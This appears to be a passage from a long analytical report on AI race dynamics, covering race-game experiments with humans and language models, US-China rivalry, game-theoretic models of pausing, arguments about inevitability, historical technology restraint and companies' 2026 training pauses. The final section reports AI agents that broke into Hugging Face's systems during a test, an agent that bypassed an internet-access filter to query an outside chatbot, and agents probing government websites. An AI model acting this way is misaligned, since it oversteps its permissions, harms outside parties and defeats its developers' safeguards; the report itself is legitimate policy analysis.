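At a 10% risk, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60%, it is better only if the rival is unsafe too, so fear is the only reason to choose it. At 90%, there is hardly any reason to choose it. Real players could change their choices from round to round, which complicates the game, but the level of risk should clearly have affected what they chose.

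Domingos and Han had registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a 90% risk than at 60%, and people with more appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically. The group with a 10% risk played moderately less safely than both, but the researchers added that group after seeing the first results.

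The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Its strongest pattern is that players copied their rivals. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, depending on the statistical model. A different model in the paper's supplement gives a weaker effect that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Domingos and Han looked for the effect only after their predictions had failed. They ran two full versions of the main analysis, and the effect was significant in one (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). In the first, the effect applied to cases in which both players had just been safe, where each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. In simpler versions, players who were ahead were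 slightly more likely to be unsafe, though this wasn't significant.

Something other than fear could also explain what the players did. A player who was behind may simply have wanted the prize. The setback applied only to winners, so a player who expected to lose had little reason to avoid risk. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one.

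Real companies differ from these players in ways that could strengthen or weaken the result. The players could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. An executive has far more to gain, but also has a board, investors, regulators and months to think. The players' tendency to copy a rival's last move resembles the way companies loosen their safety policies when others do. Copying is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about companies, but the experiment doesn't estimate how strong the effect would be.

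### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Humans chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it in 22% and 33% of those rounds.

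The best predictor of unsafe choices varied among the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano, it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 33% of the time when it was last and 20% of the time when it was leading. That looks like a response to falling behind, but the researchers call these results exploratory, and the pattern changed when they gave the models different personalities.

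It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly on a different and fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the game only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison may be much better at this, but the test didn't include them. If a model can't work out what it stands to lose, its unsafe choices aren't evidence that it would rather take a risk than fall behind.

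## Testing whether fear drives the rivalry between the United States and China

Even if every AI company wanted to slow down, the US and Chinese governments might push them to keep going because they fear each other. Bessent's remark that America can't pause because China won't is a short and much weaker version of this argument.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who built the growth model with Trammell, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will bring a decisive military and economic advantage, so the survival of the free world depends on reaching it before China does. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy.

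The argument is that a small lead in AI could become a large one. If AI made research ten times faster, a country that had it six months before its rival would complete five years of research at the old speed before the rival started. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes what some analysts fear would follow. The leader's AI might find and destroy the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A country that lost its nuclear deterrent this way could not recover it. If the winner were a dictatorship, it might stay in power forever, and even a modest chance of that could justify taking large risks to prevent it.

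TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

As *counter considerations on ai arms races* points out, advocates of racing commonly add that China would race whatever America did. There is a fair amount of evidence on this claim about Chinese aims.

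### What China wants from AI

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The government's newer plans contain little about superintelligence. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions superintelligence or AGI. It concentrates on getting AI into existing industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit the country to any of them.

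The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The most telling evidence is that China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to make its companies use domestic ones, even though the United States approved the sale, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A government that thought the next two years would decide who ruled the world would probably take every chip it could get. Blocking them makes sense if China expects a long contest and fears depending on America.

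Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is about a fourteenth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, but still a lot of money. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI.

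Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, sums up his view in the headline *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage making the same argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the American companies are racing each other. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees, describing two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers.

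Ó hÉigeartaigh has the better evidence on the Chinese government's aims, although the Transformer article isn't independent support because its author wrote a paper with him. His case is weaker on Chinese companies. Public plans are also a poor guide to what a government would do if it changed its mind, and Aschenbrenner expects the Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI.

China may also be competing hard to put AI to use sooner, rather than to build the most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts models one or two years behind America's while it spends a decade catching up on chips, and tries to win by getting AI into factories, robots and weapons first. If that is right, America has a real military rival, but building superintelligence faster does little to counter drones that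 run on ordinary AI.

### Fear and ambition on both sides

A country that races only from fear, like a company that does so, should welcome a truce it can verify. The Trump administration doesn't talk as if it would. Its AI Action Plan opens by saying the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance", which describes a prize. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", or anything else that would control or stifle superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Governments often reject in public what they would accept in private on the right terms, and nobody has offered Trump a truce with inspections. But judging by his own words, ambition is at least part of the motive.

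Some of the people who spread this fear also stand to gain from it. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Companies have since used the Chinese threat to argue against safety rules and for military contracts. After his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. Because of these incentives, hearing the claim from ten companies is not much better evidence than hearing it from one. The threat could still be real, and some of these people plainly believe in it.

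Chinese critics say American fear explains even the calls to slow down. Telecom expert Ma Jihua told the state-run Global Times that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays his comments and those of trade researcher Li Yong, who calls warnings about runaway AI a cover for American companies' interests. China's Foreign Ministry has dismissed the calls as "fearmongering".

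State media have obvious reasons to print this. But in the same essay that called for pacing, Amodei asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese copying of American models. An official in Beijing who hears the same person call for a slowdown and for chip restrictions on China can reasonably suspect that the aim is to keep China behind. On this evidence, China seems to fear being held back more than it fears American superintelligence.

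### Two leads that weren't there

The United States has raced against an imagined lead before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped launch the Manhattan Project, which built the world's first atomic bomb. But Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942, and in late 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers showing that it was far from having a bomb. The American work continued, though one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience.

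In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, fewer than America had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

In both cases, the rush continued after the fear that started it had ended, because other motives, such as the war with Japan, had taken over. Better information corrected the mistake about missiles, but the build-up continued. Fear isn't always mistaken, though. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* draws another lesson from that test, that even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

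### What an American slowdown would cost

Even if China isn't racing for superintelligence, it could catch up while America waited. ChinaTalk examined this possibility in December 2026 and estimated that China is six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without American help. The first estimate rests on work by Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of similar models. The second builds on work by the Institute for Progress, which starts from computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and on past trends that alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks China recovers about 6.5 of those months through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

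These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a limit on computing power would shorten the American lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months if all are worth the same. American developers who gave up half their computing power would lose about 3.25 months, or about half their present lead. If they gave up three quarters, they would lose all of it. The loss might be smaller, because a slower American frontier would also give China less to copy. For this reason, ChinaTalk doubts that limits on inputs would eliminate America's whole lead.

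ChinaTalk suggests that delaying releases might even widen the real gap between the two countries, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But delays wouldn't count as pacing, since capability inside the companies would grow as fast as before.

The analysis has several weak points, and they don't all lean the same way.

- Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often hold their best ones back for months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this.
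- Distillation is only part of how China follows. A developer that waits a few months can buy the same training material much more cheaply, and ideas also spread through spies, blog posts and house parties.
- American companies are already blocking distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests it has cut the harvested data by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, delayed releases would deprive China of less than ChinaTalk assumes, though the gap should then widen without them. Resellers and visible coding steps still leave ways around the blocks.
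- The conclusion covers limits and delays. If America stopped completely and China didn't, China would eventually pass it, however slowly it moved.

Estimates of the gap also vary. Asia Society puts it at two to three months, in which case halving America's computing power would wipe out the lead. Part of its evidence is that four of the six most-used models on a popular marketplace in April 2026 were Chinese. However, Asia Society itself attributes their popularity to low prices, so it says little about who has the best model. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep so many models private, as eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports. It was an awkward thing for him to admit. (He has also said, according to Mint, that China would match America's leading model sooner than Musk predicted.)

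Since 19 November 2026, new American rules have restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model is late. Someone familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all overseas computing.

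Mint reports that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. At 3.25 months per doubling, losing the remote access would set China back about 1.3 months, and losing both would set it back almost three. The United States could use those months to proceed more cautiously without losing ground to China. But such controls strain relations with Beijing, because they are what it means by containment.

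Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules would have so little effect that it's unclear whether they would help or hurt America's position. That is plausible for testing and reporting, but it doesn't extend to deep cuts in computing power. The same article equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, which implies that each halving would set America back about 3.6 to 7.2 months.

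### Whether racing pays for a state

Roussel and colleagues model two states that care only about themselves and can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C if there is a loss of control. A state that races and wins avoids a loss of control with probability s, which they set at 0.85. A state that pauses can still win, and runs no such risk if it does. Racing improves the odds of winning by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is.

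Let P be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It should pause alongside a pausing rival when

C > W · (1 − P) · (1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival when

C > s · W · (1 − P) · (e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

If two equal rivals are in a winner-takes-all contest, P is 0.5 and W is 1. With σ at 0.2, the two limits are 0.76 and 2.16. If C is 1.5, a catastrophe is one and a half times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A state's expected payoff is then 0.500 if both pause, 0.424 if it races alone, 0.168 if it pauses alone and 0.200 if both race. In the terms used for companies, greed is −0.076 and fear is 0.032. The game is a stag hunt, and with these payoffs a state should pause if it is more than about 30% confident that its rival will.

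The result changes when one state is ahead. The table compares a race between equal rivals with one in which the leader has a 73% chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Equal rivals | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
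| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

A leader has less to gain from haste, so it takes less fear of catastrophe to make it pause than it takes to stop the laggard. The awkward case for America is when C is 1, because America would pause out of self-interest while China kept racing.

The model's assumptions favor pausing. If both states pause, somebody still builds superintelligence and it is perfectly safe, so the "pause" is really slower development without the danger. If careful development still carried some risk, pausing would be worth less. The 15% risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and the model assumes that both states agree on C and that each chooses only once. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper makes a good case that restraint can serve a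 state's own interests, but it can't establish whether Washington or Beijing actually puts C above 0.76.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without a model. They argue that racing adds more danger than its advocates admit, through both nuclear instability and neglected safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, partly because spies might soon steal any advantage. That doubt matters a great deal in the moratorium model. If the loser kept half the value of winning, W would fall to 0.5, and equal rivals would pause together at any cost of catastrophe. Above a cost of 0.58, each would pause whatever the other did. (Dung is also an author of the moratorium paper, so the two aren't independent.)

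Roussel and colleagues credit Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman with the idea that the race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing is also a case against it. If superintelligence gives its first owner decisive power, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to attack while it still can, and the danger grows with the power at stake.

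Even a fairly small risk of war can matter. In the example of equal rivals, racing against a pausing state raises the chance of winning from 50% to 68%. If AI itself were perfectly safe, but racing could start a war as bad as the catastrophe in that example, a chance of war above about 8% would outweigh the gain.

### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think this danger could keep the peace. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power holds back because the others would sabotage any bid to get far ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the reasoning. China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence, so it sabotages the project or threatens to. America then backs down rather than risk a world war. On this reasoning, the safest path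 is for both to advance slowly together under that threat.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt each step. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction won't risk a war to stop it. Cyberattacks might not work, and it is hard to imagine a country bombing a nuclear power's data centres over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible leap in a rival's AI could provoke the same resolve. Taiwan is a further danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and already divides the two countries.

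Deterrence also requires a threshold that both sides can detect. Photographs revealed the missiles in Cuba, but self-improving AI is hard to detect from outside, so a country could threaten sabotage too late or in response to progress that never happened. The threat of sabotage is a reason for America not to count on winning quietly, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement.

### Cheating, and the talks so far

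The usual objection to an agreement is that China would cheat. As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Chips are easier to count. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. It did this to stop smuggling, but inspectors could use similar technology to monitor large data centres.

A lead also gives the leading country time to catch cheating. If China is six months behind, it has to close that gap before it can overtake America, so America still has time to respond if inspectors notice within three months. If the gap is only two or three months, inspectors would have to notice almost immediately. China's position is worse, because if America cheated, it would be ahead from the first day. China therefore has more to fear from weak inspection, even though America expects China to be the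 one that breaks the rules.

The two governments are holding talks on AI, but not on the speed of its development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September. Bessent said in November that they were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to share methods for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

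Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip restrictions took effect. Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

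An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, and shared testing methods would help each side judge the other's safety claims. But neither government has publicly offered the other a limit on training or computing power, so nobody has tested whether China would refuse one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December, with the dispute over chips unresolved.

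## Testing the claim that rapid development is inevitable

The usual arguments that advanced AI is inevitable support the claim that someone will build it eventually, which may be true, but not the much stronger claim that someone will build it this fast whatever we do. They are therefore not enough to show, as many people think, that it would be pointless for Washington or Beijing to propose a limit on AI training.

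### What the completion conjecture claims

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) gives a careful version of the weaker claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that "if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

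He mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to build. Or people might be able to build it but never do so, even though research in general continues. The conjecture also doesn't apply to a world where research stops, for example because civilisation collapses.

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't include a date either. He says that funding one line of research rather than another can bring some capabilities sooner. He claims only that the neglected ones will be developed eventually, perhaps once progress elsewhere has made them easy. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody builds superintelligence, so the average wait is five years. If restrictions cut the chance to 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years, but there is still a 99.8% chance that somebody builds it within three centuries. The conjecture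 holds in both cases, so we can't use it to judge whether restrictions would work.

The conjecture also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. People who want superintelligence mainly because it could cure ageing might get the cure from narrower tools. This won't reassure someone who thinks general machine intelligence is itself a basic capability, but even then, Bostrom points out, having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

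A technology can develop slowly even when demand for it is strong. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace thinks many people treat any temporary delay as no delay at all. That is a bad mistake when a year or two of safety work could matter a great deal. AI companies have also shown that they can slow down. OpenAI paused training in September 2026, and Anthropic put off its next base model by at least six weeks.

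### "If we don't, someone else will"

A company can accept all this and still argue that holding back on its own would achieve nothing. Altman reasoned this way in 2015, when he told Musk that if nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in a 1975 paper, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did the work, but says another scientist will do it if he refuses. Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything, because there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

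Glover doesn't think the common reply "what if everyone did that?" helps, because a fair description of the scientist's choice has to include the fact that a replacement is waiting. If every scientist in that position took the job, the result would be the same as if this one did. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous, as when a country disarms without considering its enemies.

Glover thinks a better reply is to look for effects the excuse leaves out. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the replacement might not have done. A refusal on principle can also make the work less respectable among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Small effects can also build on themselves in what he calls spirals, as when each person who sells a currency makes others more likely to sell.

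He admits that these effects aren't always enough. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work, taking the job may be justified. A famous person's refusal matters more, and he gives Bertrand Russell as an example. A leading AI company is much more like Russell than the obscure scientist, because its rivals, investors and governments would notice if it stopped.

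An individual researcher at the company has less influence but may still make a difference. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every villager's plate instead. No villager would notice one missing bean, but all 100 villagers go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to everyone, which adds up to one lunch. Likewise, if 1,000 researchers together bring superintelligence forward by ten months, each is responsible for about seven hours of that time.

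Some people would refuse the weapons job even if refusing made no difference. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. He is sceptical, because other people may be worse off if we keep our own hands clean. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper, questions his view of fairness. Glover sees nothing unfair in skipping a vote when this makes nobody else's task harder, but someone who cares about fairness may think that not doing our part is wrong in itself.

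### How long a withdrawal delays arrival

Suppose three developers are on course to build superintelligence in 24, 26 and 30 months. If the first withdraws, the second builds it in 26 months, a delay of two months. If the first two withdraw, the delay is six months, and if only the second withdraws, there is no delay.

The second developer would therefore be right that its own withdrawal would change nothing. But if the first developer has already stopped, the second's withdrawal adds four months of delay. So "someone else will do it" can be true when one company stops alone but not when others stop too.

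The example also assumes that the followers work independently, when in reality they copy the leader's methods, train on its models' answers and learn from its mistakes. Suppose a follower would arrive in T months, but loses a share f of its speed when the leader's work is no longer available. It then arrives in

T/(1 − f)

months. The delays compared with the original 24 months are as follows.

| Share of speed the followers lose | Delay if the first withdraws | Delay if the first two withdraw |
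|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 8.5 months | 13.5 months |
| One third | 15 months | 21 months |
| Half | 28 months | 36 months |

Even modest copying makes the leader's withdrawal several times more effective. China's dependence on American progress suggests that such copying is common. The figures in the right-hand column may also be too low, because the third developer would lose whatever it had been learning from the second.

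On the other hand, the leader's researchers and investors may move to the second developer. If that makes the second developer 8.3% faster and the withdrawal doesn't otherwise slow it, it arrives in 24 months and the withdrawal causes no delay. A withdrawal might also put a more careless company in front, but that is a different objection from the claim that withdrawing would achieve nothing.

The excuse that rapid development is inevitable is even weaker when a company uses it to justify entering the race. Suppose the fastest of three developers would reach superintelligence in 24 months. A fourth that would get there in 22 months brings superintelligence forward by two months, which none of the others would have done.

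Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about withdrawals. Grace quotes him as saying in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world about a year later, and five other groups would be able to do so within two years of the first. He concluded that restraint by the leading labs would only delay the disaster unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. But Amodei wants about a year or two of extra time for alignment work. Grace adds that public opinion and international relations can change a lot in that time, so the first year of delay might lead to several more.

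### Technologies that people held back

If powerful incentives always led people to develop a technology, there would be few valuable technologies that people could build but don't. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for exceptions, in which somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and many more that it hasn't.

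The largest of the three cases is geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments. The other two cases are nuclear power, which several countries have banned or made very expensive, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

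These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. They don't show how often restraint works, because the project collects only cases where somebody held back. AI Impacts also says it is often unclear who would have profited. For example, a cooler planet benefits everyone, but no company can charge everyone for it. AI companies can charge for their product, so they have a stronger reason to continue.

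Restraint isn't always wise. Grace reports that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

#### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared that a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. Scientists largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The field then grew quickly, and by 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by combining DNA.

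The researchers closest to the work asked for the pause themselves, and it ended once they agreed on rules. But it lasted only about seven months, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Scientists also needed public grants and wanted to publish, so they would have found it hard to benefit from breaking the rules in secret.

#### Human cloning

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, although no binding worldwide treaty prohibits it. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys, so technical difficulty is probably not the only reason.

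Grace finds this case striking because countries with very different cultures reached the same policy without negotiating it. She also mentions the scientist in China who went to prison for editing babies' genes. But there is little demand for cloned babies. A country hoping for more talented citizens would have to wait about 20 years for them to grow up, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks.

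#### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

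The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe the United States had really given up its own weapons. The United States had given them up, but fear of a secret American programme helped sustain the Soviet one.

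| Case | Commercial value | Ease of detection | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Promising but unproven | Hard from outside, but scientists published their results | A small community of specialists |
| Human cloning | Low | A pregnancy is easy to hide, but a famous success is not | Many laboratories could try |
| Soviet biological weapons | None, but the military wanted them | Very hard | A few governments |
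| Frontier AI | Over $100 billion a year in revenue for two companies | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose is not | A handful of leaders, with others months behind |

Frontier AI has by far the highest commercial value of these technologies, which makes restraint harder than it was for DNA research or cloning. It is probably easier to detect than the Soviet programme, because it needs enormous numbers of chips. But it is harder to detect than a nuclear power station, which, as AI Impacts notes, anyone can recognise early in its construction. The small number of leading developers makes restraint easier at first, but less so as others catch up.

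Unlike in most of these cases, developers also have a selfish reason for caution, because a catastrophe would kill them too. However, restraint may have to work better than it has before. The danger from nuclear power stations grows roughly in proportion to their number, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the danger. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a rule that stops nine developers out of ten may not be enough.

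The norms can also break suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

### How believing in a race can start one

Grace describes a simple game in which two developers each choose whether to build a dangerous AI. Building costs 1 unit and, if either developer builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything they have, which is worth 10. If they survive and only one has built the AI, that developer takes the other's 10.

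If neither developer builds, both get 0. If both build, each can expect −6. If only one builds, it can expect −1 and the other −10. This is another stag hunt, and each should hold back only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will do the same.

Suppose each is 90% confident that the other won't build, so neither builds. Then both read in a popular book that a race is inevitable, and their confidence falls to 70%. Both now build, and each sees the other building and concludes that the book was right. The change in their beliefs alone has taken them from 0 to −6.

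Something similar could happen between countries. China may not be racing towards superintelligence now, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already argued that talk of a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely, whether or not the race is real.

Believing that rapid development is inevitable can also stop people from trying to change the outcome. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. Most of the witnesses represented the technology industry, and speakers used their account of AI's future to present other ways of governing it as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Politicians who accept that a rule can't work won't pass it, and the lack of rules then looks like proof that nobody could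 have stopped the technology. Changing course also gets harder once companies have built data centres and customers depend on them.

Some of the people who spread this belief build AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes Altman, who in 2021 called the future that technology will bring "unstoppable." *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that essays by Altman and Amodei present AGI as the natural next stage of history. In one passage, Altman goes from melting sand to making chips to creating AI, as if no one had to decide to take these steps. Both men now want to pace AI development, which would make no sense if its speed were already fixed.

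These studies are good evidence that the belief is common and politically useful, but much weaker evidence that it has made anyone hurry, because they analyse what people said rather than how fast anyone worked. The Soviet weapons programme is better evidence of such an effect, although distrust of America was surely not its only cause.

### If it really were inevitable

An inevitable outcome can still be bad. If a flood is certain to reach a town, people have reason to build walls and move uphill, but not to open the dam early. Bostrom similarly avoids calling the growth of technology "progress", because new capabilities don't necessarily make life better.

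The claim is also a poor argument for speeding up. If advanced AI would arrive at the same time whatever anyone did, subsidies would waste money and safety rules would not delay it. Yet people who call AI unstoppable often warn that rules would ruin it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should beat China by innovating faster, without burdening developers with "European-style regulations". He can consistently hold that rules would slow America without slowing the world, but then he needs to show that other countries would fully make up for the lost American work.

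In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, a technology ethicist says people in many fields are told to learn to use AI or be left out of the future. This may be good advice for a worker with no influence over AI companies, but it is much worse for a government that can affect what those companies do.

The best defence of inevitability is that it's prudent to plan for things we can't prevent. Suppose advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a group can either campaign to stop it or work on making it safer. A campaign with a 5% chance of success would lower the risk to 19%. If safety work would lower it to 15%, the campaign would need a 25% chance of success to do as well. Someone who thinks a ban is hopeless can therefore be right to put all their effort into safety work.

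But preparation takes time, so this person should usually welcome even a temporary delay. The reply also doesn't justify a company preparing for superintelligence by building it sooner, unless the company can show that the world is safer if that company is ahead.

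## Judging the ways to slow down, alone, by agreement or by law

If AI companies hurry because they fear one another, we would expect them to slow down when they have less to fear. Events in 2026 tested this only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work, six companies signed an accord at the White House, and OpenAI and Anthropic asked for rules that would also bind their rivals.

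### OpenAI's two pauses

In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on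 17 November, about eleven weeks after the first Astra.

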